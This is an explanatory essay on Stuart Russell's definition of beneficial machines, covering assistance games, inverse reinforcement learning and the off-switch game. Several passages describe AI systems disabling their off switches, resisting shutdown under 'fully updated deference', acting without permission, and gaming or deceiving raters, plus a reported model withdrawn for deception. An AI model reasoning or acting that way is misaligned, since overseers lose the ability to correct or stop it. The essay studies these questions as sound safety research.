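# Stuart Russell's definition of beneficial machines: "Machines are beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve ..."

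## The sentence, its sources and the definition it replaces

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a different aim for artificial intelligence (AI) in his definition of beneficial machines. For most of the field's history, researchers have worked on machines that achieve whatever goal someone gives them. Russell thinks this was the wrong aim and that researchers should judge a machine by how well its actions serve what people want.

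Russell works in the field he criticizes. He and Peter Norvig wrote its standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than 1,300 universities use. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual radio series, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). The definition appears in the first chapter of his 2019 book for general readers.

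### Three sentences

In *Human Compatible*, Russell reaches his definition through two older ones. The first is about people: "Humans are intelligent to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve ..." According to Russell, AI researchers applied this idea to machines almost unchanged: "Machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve ..." His own definition changes two words: "Machines are beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve ..."

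An objective is whatever an agent acts to bring about, such as reaching a destination for a self-driving car, checkmate for a chess program, or more generally maximising a reward or minimising a cost. The word "expected" draws on the mathematics of expected value, which began with gambling. The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A 20 percent chance of $10 has an expected value of $2, and a 5 percent chance of $100 has an expected value of $5, so the second bet is better.

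Money is a poor measure for large sums. Russell offers a choice between $10 million for certain and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble's expected value is one dollar higher, but almost nobody would take it. Daniel Bernoulli, the eighteenth-century Swiss mathematician who noticed the problem, suggested that people weigh utility, a number for how good an outcome is for someone, and that utility grows more slowly than money. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would tempt them to give up a sure ten million, and they said about 50 percent. If nothing has utility 0 and ten million has utility 1, a billion has a utility of only about 2 for them, so the 1 percent gamble is worth about 0.02, compared with 1 for the sure ten million.

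In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if to maximise expected utility. (One of the conditions: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.) The "as if" matters. An eyelid that shuts before a finger reaches the eye does the rational thing, in Russell's example, and nobody has calculated anything. For an action a, the quantity is

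EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. Russell's sentences differ in whose action and whose utility go into the formula. For human intelligence both are the human's, and for machine intelligence both are the machine's. For a beneficial machine, the machine supplies the action and people supply the utility. Nothing in the mathematics makes a machine's two scores rise together.

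### Where the wording comes from

Russell objected in *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a January 2017 talk at Asilomar in California, that AI, economics, statistics and related fields all treat the objective as supplied from outside. Near the end he asked, "Can we change the way AI defines itself?" He pointed out that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and doesn't need to add that they stay up. The slides don't yet contain the three sentences.

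Their earliest datable appearance is in a popular science magazine article, Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, where Russell numbered them and added that the last was probably what the field should have aimed for all along. The article is undated, but a note at its foot advertises a dialogue between Russell and Richard Sargeant at Westminster Abbey on 20 November, in a season called Embracing Global Challenges. Westminster Abbey's *Past Institute events* lists the dialogue in that season, next to a lecture from 2018, and the recording, Westminster Abbey's *Have the machines taken over?* (2018), went online on 27 November 2018. So the sentence had been published by 20 November 2018, a year before the book that made it known.

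That also means the sentence predates Russell's essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine", where one might expect to find it. The essay appeared in February 2019 in *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019), a collection of twenty-five essays on AI. A US congressional committee later released a manuscript of the collection, which Epstein Exposed (2025) reproduces under the book's working title, *Deep Thinking*. Russell's essay in that manuscript doesn't contain the sentence. It ends with the same demand in other words, that AI should become a field concerned with "systems that are provably beneficial for humans". (Russell calls a machine "provably beneficial" if a theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with it.) Anyone who credits the wording to the essay would have to show that he added it between manuscript and print.

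By early 2019 Russell was using the sentence in his lectures. A new set of slides, again titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, put all three sentences under the heading "Where did we go wrong?" In an October 2019 *New York Times* article, reposted on the blog The Lowdown, he dropped the sentence about humans and contrasted only the two about machines. *Human Compatible* came out the same month. In the Penguin edition, the sentence about beneficial machines is on page 11, two pages after the others. He introduces it rather modestly, with "So let's try this".

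### Reading it word by word

The phrase "to the extent that" makes benefit a matter of degree, so a route planner that saves its user ten minutes is a little beneficial. Russell uses his parallel sentence about intelligence the same way, and finds a little intelligence even in the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims for longer when it senses more glucose and tumbles when it senses less.

The words "can be expected" mean that we judge a machine's actions by their probable results at the time it acts. Russell's plan to leave his house in Paris at 11:30 for a 2:15 flight was sensible even if the taxi broke down. Buying a lottery ticket to pay for a house is a bad plan, even for the person who wins. But the definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. If the probabilities are the machine's own, a machine with confident and false beliefs could count as beneficial while it did harm. If they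 are ours, we have to forecast the behaviour of something cleverer than we are, and Russell himself calls the actions of such machines unpredictable. Later in the book, he writes that an intelligent entity does what is likely to get it what it wants "given what it has perceived". This suggests using the machine's evidence, but doesn't specify which probabilities that evidence supports.

"Our" refers to all eight billion people, and in the newspaper article Russell also includes future generations. How one machine could serve people who disagree is a separate problem.

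The definition sets a standard for results and doesn't specify what goal to build into the machine. If someone wrote down everything that people care about, without a mistake, and built it into a machine as a fixed objective, that machine would work in exactly the way Russell objects to, yet it would be as beneficial as its abilities allowed. He more or less concedes this in the *New York Times*, where he complains that it makes no sense to build machines that benefit us only if we write down our objectives "completely and correctly". He prefers a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and learns it from what they do. To get from the definition to that design, he needs the further premise that nobody can write a complete and correct list of our objectives. He sometimes conflates the definition with the design. Immediately after the sentence in the newspaper article, he describes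 machines that have our objectives as their "only guiding principle", which is a claim about what goes on inside them.

Russell keeps the existing meaning of "intelligent" but objects to treating intelligence in that sense as the goal. In his words, "The very definition of success in AI is wrong". A machine that is highly intelligent by the old definition can still be dangerous by the new one.

### The case against the standard model

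Russell wants to replace what he calls the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. The same pattern appears well beyond AI. Engineers design autopilots to minimise deviations from level flight, statisticians design algorithms to minimise prediction errors, and governments choose policies to speed up GDP growth. Russell's argument against the standard model has three premises, and his critics do not all attack the same one.

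Russell starts from the claim that a machine of this kind optimises only the objective people give it. He holds that machines have no objectives of their own, so anything the designers leave out carries no weight. His example is a system whose task is to make the oceans less acidic. If its objective counts only acidity, a good enough optimiser will use up any amount of atmospheric oxygen for even the smallest improvement. It would do this without malice, because its objective gives oxygen no value.

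The next premise is that people cannot state their objectives completely. Russell illustrates this with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish, even with his food and drink. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), made the general point in *Science* in 1960. He had just seen a checkers program by Arthur Samuel learn to play far better than Samuel did. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we need to be certain that the goal we give it is "the purpose which we really desire". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an earlier essay of his, "The Machine Age", in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask of them and not what we ought to ask.

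Nobody has proved the premise that people cannot state their objectives in full, and it is false for some tasks, such as chess, where the rules state the whole objective. The support for it is inductive, since people who try to write down what they want in an open setting keep finding afterwards that they left something out. These omissions matter more as machines gain a wider reach, because the machines can then affect more of what people care about. Russell makes roughly this argument in *If We Succeed* (2022) and expects the standard model to become "progressively untenable" in real-world uses.

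The last premise concerns capability. When a weak machine has the wrong objective, its owner notices, resets it and tries again, a point Russell takes from Wiener. A more capable machine finds more extreme ways to satisfy the wrong objective. It also has a reason to prevent the reset, since it can't achieve anything while it is off, though a different design might remove that reason. If we put a wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than we are, Russell concludes, "it will achieve the objective, and we lose". The argument needs both this premise and the one before it, because greater capability is welcome if the objective is right, and a wrong objective may do little harm if the machine is weak.

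Russell thinks we have already had a foretaste on social media. The algorithms that choose what users see typically maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item. According to Russell, changing users to make them more predictable achieves this better than learning what they like, and people with extreme political views are more predictable. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

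Scott Alexander admired the book but objected to this part of it. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he cites a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and studies of YouTube suggesting that its recommendations do not tend to radicalise viewers and may even do the reverse. He acknowledges that correlational studies are poor evidence, and that some people had told him YouTube's earlier algorithms, which the researchers did not examine, were much worse. He also grants that Russell is aware of most such objections, though only a careful reader will notice.

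The mechanism Russell describes is also incomplete, because an algorithm that maximises only the chance of the next click gains nothing by changing how its user will think next month. The incentive to reshape people appears when a system also counts their later clicks and can learn how today's choices affect them. Some recommendation systems may well work like that, but Russell's description of click-through does not show that they do. The example is therefore better evidence that a wrong objective could change people than that one already has. His argument still holds without the example, but it becomes more of a forecast.

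### Is the danger real, and is it near?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Russell in the *New York Times* in October 2019, under the headline "We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'" Russell had asked readers to imagine a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell doubted that a machine could be clever enough to do this yet lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted it. She argued that human intelligence is closely integrated, so one can't remove emotions, desires and a sense of self and expect the rest to grow without limit.

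David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for *Nature* the same month and was harsher. He found Russell's account of intelligence inconsistent and, where it was clear, too narrow, because it reduces intelligence to skill at reaching goals. He saw little intelligence in a robot that cooks the family cat for dinner. He was also not convinced that superintelligent machines would ever arrive.

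Russell had already answered an objection similar to Mitchell's, which he attributes to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In the manuscript that Epstein Exposed reproduces, he remarks that nobody can work out from a chessboard and its pieces that the goal is checkmate, because the same set can be used to play suicide chess. Likewise, knowing how the world works does not determine what to aim for. That seems right, and it answers half of Mitchell's objection, since a machine could understand that its makers want to stay alive and still have an objective that doesn't include their survival. The chess argument can't settle the other half, which is her empirical bet that engineers will not get very great general competence without also getting something like human judgement.

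The best reply to Leslie is that the label doesn't matter much. A robot that puts the cat in the oven does the same harm even if we call it stupid. Russell's argument depends on machines being very good at achieving goals, whatever we call that skill. On whether such machines will arrive, he recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is a warning against confident denial, but it gives no reason to think that any particular breakthrough is close.

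In *Russell's Human Compatible*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that Russell wants AI and its neighbouring disciplines to give up simple fixed objectives, such as minimising travel time in a GPS or maximising profit in a trading program, although he sounds as if he only wants a few bright people to look into the problem. On Hanson's reading, Russell would replace these objectives with systems that infer one integrated picture of all human preferences from everything people have ever done, and use it for every automated decision. Hanson thought Russell had not come close to justifying such a large and expensive change. Future AI might consist of many small services, none with a global scope of action, in which case the danger would look quite different.

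Russell's definition requires less change than this reading suggests, though he encourages the reading by talking of tearing out part of the field's foundations. A GPS with a fixed objective already does well under the definition, because it can damage so little of what people care about. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Russell says that the standard model worked well "when the machines were stupid and had a limited scope of action". The major change is for machines with a wide scope, so if Hanson is right that there will be few of those, less will have to change.

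Hanson also thought it was too early to start preparing. Russell often asks whether we would wait until 2068 to prepare for an asteroid due in 2069, to show that when to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on the date of impact. Hanson answered that we know what an asteroid is. Russell's warning seemed to him more like hearing in 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons, when it would have been sensible to gather resources and wait for a concrete design to worry about.

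Russell had made this objection easier by guessing in 2019 that superintelligent AI was some eighty years away, or around 2099. He called that considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate, and he was fairly confident that there was some time left because several major breakthroughs were still needed. In 2026 eighty years looks much too long. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. No machine yet outdoes people at every kind of real-world decision, so the guess is not strictly wrong. But Hanson advised waiting for concrete designs, and these now exist and have more than a billion users.

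## The three principles and how a machine would learn what we want

In *Human Compatible*, Russell turns his definition into three principles for designing machines. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of whole possible futures, which covers everything the person cares about.

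The idea predates the book. According to Quanta Magazine, it came to Russell in 2014 on the Paris metro, while he was learning Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* for a choir rehearsal. It struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. That left open how a machine could know what would improve it. A few months later, while talking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, he saw that a machine might find out through inverse reinforcement learning. He had introduced this technique in 1998 to infer what someone wants from what they do.

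### What each principle rules out

The principle about objectives rules out machines with interests of their own, including an interest in survival. Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics tells a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with human safety or human orders. Russell (2017), in the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, said that his principle violates this law because his robot has no interest in preserving itself. In a later podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he said instead that the law is unnecessary. A broken robot can't help anyone, so a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences already has a reason to stay in working order. The two remarks are consistent if survival is only a means of satisfying those preferences, so that the machine has no reason to preserve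 itself once people would be better off without it.

Russell thinks the same principle protects human independence. In the long run people don't want to become helpless, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie our shoelaces, as parents do with a child who is old enough to learn. This argument depends heavily on how "preferences" is defined, since someone whose shoes are untied may well prefer help now.

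Under the principle about uncertainty, a machine can't treat any stated objective as complete. In slides from 2019, Russell gives the example of software that labels photographs. Programmers typically count every labelling mistake as equally bad. When the software then labels a person as a gorilla, its owner spends millions on the public relations disaster. Software that was uncertain about how bad each mistake would be would label the safe pictures, return "don't know" for the others and ask people for guidance.

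One might worry that a robot this uncertain would never do anything. Russell's answer is that a request for coffee tells the robot that coffee is worth more to this person than it had assumed. It doesn't need to know how she feels about the carpet as long as it leaves the carpet alone. Leaving things alone is usually safe, he argues, because the world is already roughly the way people have arranged it to suit themselves. (The argument is weaker for things nobody arranged, such as diseases.)

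The principle about behaviour rules out a list of values that the designers write themselves. In his 2022 essay, Russell counts commands, requests, permissions, inaction, artefacts and social structures as behaviour, so a machine could learn from a law or a wheelchair ramp as well as from what someone buys.

### Why "preferences" replaced "values"

In the January 2017 Asilomar slides, Russell worded the principles slightly differently, writing of "human values" and calling human behaviour the "best source" of information about them. By 2019 he had replaced values with preferences, and in the book he called behaviour the "ultimate source". "Ultimate" is an improvement because "best" implies that behaviour has rival sources, such as philosophy books, when writing a philosophy book is also something people do.

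Russell replaced the word "values" because people misunderstood it. He had already told his TED audience that he didn't mean "touchy-feely, goody-goody values", only whatever a person would prefer their life to be like. In *Human-Compatible AI*, an extract from the book published in Noema, he explains that in ordinary speech, values help people resolve moral dilemmas. He wanted the technical meaning used in economics and AI, where value is roughly the same as utility and applies to "anything from pizza to paradise".

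He also objects to describing his project as putting values into machines, which he calls "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid". A designer who installs values can install the wrong ones, just as Midas wished for the wrong thing. Russell wants designers to give the machine a way to learn people's preferences instead. They still have to choose the machine's initial beliefs and how it should infer preferences from behaviour, so some of their own judgement goes in anyway.

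### From watching people to helping them

Reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and works out which reward would explain it. People do this all the time, as Russell points out in the 80,000 Hours interview. We see someone press buttons at a cash machine and take the notes, and we conclude that they wanted money. If they step back and do it all again, we are puzzled, until we notice the camera and realise that they are acting in a film. In the Bayesian version of the technique, a machine starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible set of preferences, and updates it by the rule

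P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ),

where θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences. A possibility gains probability if it makes the observed behaviour more likely than its rivals do.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), a paper Russell co-wrote, identifies two flaws in having a robot simply adopt the objectives that inverse reinforcement learning infers from people's behaviour. First, a robot that watched people in the morning would learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to get coffee for them. Second, the technique assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare beans are, and a good pupil asks what the button with the steam symbol does.

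Their solution is a game for two players, which researchers now call an assistance game. Russell names the human Harriet and the robot Robbie. Both can see the state of the world, s. Harriet also knows θ, which Robbie can't see, though he has a prior over it. At each step Harriet takes an action h and Robbie an action r, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ). They try to maximise its expected total,

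E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The shared reward removes the coffee problem, because Robbie does well when Harriet gets her coffee. It also gives her a reason to teach and him a reason to learn, although neither is written into the rules. Robbie doesn't have to copy what he sees, either. In his TED talk, Russell gives the example of a passport official who takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling. A robot that understood this would help get the children to school without taking bribes itself.

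Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward signal as the goal. Suppose a robot scores a point whenever its owner says "thank you". A weak robot can score only by being useful, but a strong one could hold her at gunpoint and make her say it a million times, as in an example from Slate Star Codex. In the Asilomar slides, Russell concludes that the mathematical framework is wrong and that a reward signal is a human action that carries information about the true reward. On that view, a forced "thank you" is worthless because it no longer indicates whether she is satisfied. This works only if the robot's model of its owner is good enough to recognise that threats break the link between her thanks and her satisfaction.

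### Paperclips and staples

A small example, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised and Russell used in his 2019 slides, shows how teaching emerges. Harriet wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ. The true value of θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 49 cents and a staple 51, but Robbie starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes two items. Robbie sees them and then chooses to make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

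| Harriet makes | Value | Robbie then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| one of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| two paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples. But if Robbie assumes that she is making what she likes best, he can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. His average estimate of a paperclip's value is then 25 cents, so making 90 staples looks best by far. If she makes one of each instead, he infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each. Harriet loses two cents on her own turn with this choice but gains $4.10 on Robbie's.

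Making one of each leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51 dollars whatever θ is. Two staples lead to 92(1 − θ) dollars and two paperclips to 92θ. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, that is, when a paperclip is worth between about 44.6 and 55.4 cents. Robbie's replies are still his best if he knows Harriet reasons this way, so neither of them can do better by changing strategy alone.

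The example also shows why uncertainty is of little use to a machine that cannot learn. If Robbie could not observe Harriet's behavior, he would have only the average of his prior, 50 cents, to go by, and would always make 50 of each, just as a machine with a fixed objective would. Russell makes the same point in general terms, saying that the real difference from the standard model is the information about preferences that reaches the machine while it runs. In this example, a single choice by Harriet raises the average value of Robbie's output under his prior from $50 to about $67.78.

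Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation, in which a robot watched a route across a grid and inferred which areas were valuable. Some routes went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while others made a detour to show the robot other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after watching the routes with detours. A program played the human in both cases, so the result shows that teaching helps the robot, but not whether real people teach this way.

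### The choice of prior

When Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked what would stop a clever robot from getting rid of its uncertainty, Russell replied that it would "only become more certain as it becomes more correct". Whether this is true depends on the robot's prior. Slate Star Codex discusses a case from the book in which a robot has excellent evidence that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, but she actually values it at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's prior gives this possibility a probability of zero, the robot can never learn the truth, because the updating rule multiplies by the prior, so the result is always zero.

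The robot could learn that her price depends on the day even if it gave that idea only a small probability at first. Suppose it starts at 1 percent, then sees her turn down paperclips at 50 cents on two weekdays. If each refusal is twenty times as likely under that idea as under a constant price, the probability rises to about 80 percent.

Giving every possibility some probability keeps the robot from ruling out a person's true preferences, but a robot that takes every possible pattern equally seriously can't generalise. In Scott Alexander's example from his review, it would learn only what this person thinks of paperclips at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January, when she is standing in her bedroom. The robot needs a prior that favours simple patterns without excluding complicated ones. Russell admits that there is "no working example" for preferences of this kind, but says that current thinking about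 machine learning covers the general idea. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

Russell expects machines to form an initial prior about human preferences from everything people have written, then refine it for each individual, such as a vegan who voted for Trump. He knows that books are a biased sample that overrepresents kings and princes. His central claim, the theorem that a robot in an assistance game never leaves the human worse off, depends on assumptions about the prior too, including which possibilities it covers. If the prior excludes a person's true preferences, the machine can become very confident and still be wrong.

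### What researchers have built

For years researchers could handle only tiny assistance games, which had about ten possible goals and involved tasks such as collecting lemons on a grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house out of blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point for each correct action and lose a point for each wrong one.

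A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped a little, but that objective was slightly wrong. The researchers warned that such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

In AssistanceZero, a neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A separate search procedure uses these estimates to choose the assistant's action. It is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at superhuman level. The assistant trained with a simulated builder modelled on recordings of five people. AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human expert, built 3 percent and reduced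 the builder's actions by four.

In a test with real people, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the imitator got 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

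This is good evidence that a machine can learn a goal by watching, even when there are astronomically many possible goals. But the only thing hidden from the assistant was the plan. The researchers had written the scoring rule, and only blocks counted, so the game had none of the unmentioned preferences that worry Russell. The houses in training and testing also came from the same collection, which gave the assistant a nearly ideal prior.

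In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, published *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which presents the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. The guarantee compares what the two players earn with what the best pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Over many rounds, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of that amount, apart from a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. The team also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about the limits of computation is false. The guarantee covers the worst case, and players should do better in many games.

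However, the guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. Harriet must follow an algorithm too, and the assistant must see the true reward after each round. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover a machine that changes its user's tastes.

### Language models and the word "alignment"

Companies have trained most chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare answers, a program learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Ratings are human behaviour, so this method follows Russell's principle about learning from behaviour, but it neglects his principle about uncertainty because the predicted rating serves as a fixed objective. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a chatbot can therefore gain from a bad answer that fools the rater. It also has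 little reason to ask what the user meant, since people usually rate one answer at a time. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user really wants, so the chatbot gains nothing by fooling the user, and asking a question can be worth the delay.

They did not test their assistant against one trained on ratings, because training on ratings is difficult in Minecraft, where it is hard to tell whether a single step to the left was helpful. But they sketch an assistance game for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another language model, which knows the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the judge could be a set of hidden tests, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs that the user would never notice. The game would also bring back a reward signal, so an assistant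 that could fool the judge would be rewarded for doing so. The researchers claim only that there would be "less incentive for deception", which seems about right.

In 2022 Russell called language models' understanding of language "brittle and often parrot-like" and expected AI to return within a decade to systems built from separate, well-defined parts. So far the field has moved in the opposite direction. His later criticism has held up better. *Progress Report* (2023), which he wrote with the staff of his research centre, says that these models "are not designed in the traditional sense" and work according to unknown principles. That is a problem for his approach, because nobody can inspect an ordinary language model to find its prior or check what it counts as evidence about our preferences. AssistanceZero shows that neural networks don't have to be like this. Its network gives a probability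 for every type of block in every place, but only because the researchers designed it to.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's interview *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. People take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a job engineers can finish before leaving the machine to run by itself.

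The headline is only a small retreat. Robbie never learns the exact price of a paperclip. After seeing one of each, he estimates it at 50 cents when the true price is 49, and he still makes the right choice. But Russell has lowered his hopes in one respect. The 2016 paper offered a formal definition of the value alignment problem and ended by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". If machines never fully converge, their behavior while they are still partly wrong matters a great deal, especially whether they let people stop them.

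## Would such a machine let itself be switched off?

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. He is responding to Alan Turing, who in a 1951 radio address imagined people "turning off the power at strategic moments". A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee can't do so once it's switched off, so it should disable its off switch. In slides from 2020, Russell adds that it should also Taser all the other customers at Starbucks.

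A robot that is unsure what people want can reason that someone would switch it off only if it were doing something wrong. It doesn't know exactly what counts as wrong, but its objective is to avoid doing wrong, so it should leave the switch alone. Russell's strongest claim for his design is that such a machine would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off, without a special rule that tells it to.

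### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turns this reasoning into a small model. Robbie has an action in mind that is worth U to Harriet. Harriet knows U, but Robbie doesn't. He can act at once, which yields U, or switch himself off, which yields 0. He can also tell her his plan and wait for her to either let him go ahead or switch him off. As in any assistance game, they both receive the same payoff.

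If Harriet always chooses what is better for her, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. The three options are therefore worth

acting: E[U]  switching off: 0  waiting: E[max(U, 0)],

where E stands for the average under Robbie's beliefs. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than either of the other two values. Waiting is strictly best if Robbie thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

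In an example from *Human Compatible*, the action is booking Harriet an expensive hotel, and Robbie thinks every value of U from −40 to 60 is equally likely.

| Robbie's choice | If U is positive (60%) | If U is negative (40%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel | 30 on average | −20 on average | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for Harriet | 30 on average | 0 | 18 |

The gain of 8 comes entirely from the bad hotels that Harriet turns down. A lightning strike would also stop Robbie, but lightning is no more likely to strike when the hotel is bad. If Harriet's decision were equally unrelated to U, Robbie could never do better by waiting than by picking the better of his other two options.

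### When Harriet makes mistakes

Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. She then misses some good hotels and accepts some bad ones, and waiting is worth

(1 − e) × 18 − e × 8 = 18 − 26e.

This is more than 10 only when e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. Robbie should wait even if Harriet is wrong three times in ten, because he knows so little himself.

Now suppose he has learned more about her and is sure that U lies between 5 and 15. Booking is still worth 10. Waiting is worth 10 if she never makes a mistake and 10(1 − e) if she sometimes does, so any chance of error favours booking without asking. Robbie is still uncertain, since the best case is three times as good as the worst, but he no longer doubts that U is positive, and that doubt was his only reason to wait. Russell's slogan that uncertainty makes machines deferential is therefore too broad,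 because a machine can be unsure how good an action is and still be sure that nobody should stop it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if Robbie is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if Harriet is perfectly rational. They didn't regard this as a defect, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

"The Off-Switch Game" also models a milder kind of human error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. Harriet lets Robbie go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable Harriet. With β at 10, she accepts a hotel worth 30 about 95 percent of the time, but a hotel worth 1 only slightly more than half the time. In the first hotel example, she then makes the wrong choice about 14 percent of the time, and waiting is still worth about 16.5. If she made errors at the same overall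 rate but was equally likely to err on important and trivial choices, waiting would be worth only about 14.4.

Making a machine as unsure as possible may not be a good way to make it safe. In the simulations, greater uncertainty strengthened Robbie's incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it made him less useful. He served Harriet best when his uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss of usefulness was steeper when he had more actions to choose from, which suggests the problem could be worse for more capable machines.

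Harriet also needs to know what she is approving. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files that works either only on the old version of her operating system or only on the new one. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only Harriet knows which system she has. Code that works gains her 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one, but the newer code crashes the old system and loses her 5 points. If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on the old system, where she has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 5, and agree on the new one. An assistant with the older code then gets permission only on the new system, where its code doesn't work. It does 1.5 points better on average by running the code without asking, even though Harriet has made no mistake. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her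 which code it has.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a related objection that he and his colleagues call "fully updated deference". They argue that a machine has reason to defer to people only while it can still learn from them. If it can foresee a time when it has learned all it can, it may resist being switched off now so that it can act later on what it learns.

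Scott Alexander explains the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). A machine assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. If a perfect result is worth 1, guessing between the other two is worth 0.5. If people left to themselves would achieve 0.6, the machine does better to let them switch it off than to guess. But it does better still if it resists, finds out which of the two they want and makes that, which is worth 1. People actually want none of the three, but the machine never considered that possibility.

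The off-switch paper anticipated part of this. In its model, Robbie can learn about U only from whether Harriet presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that a robot's deference depends on how it gets its information.

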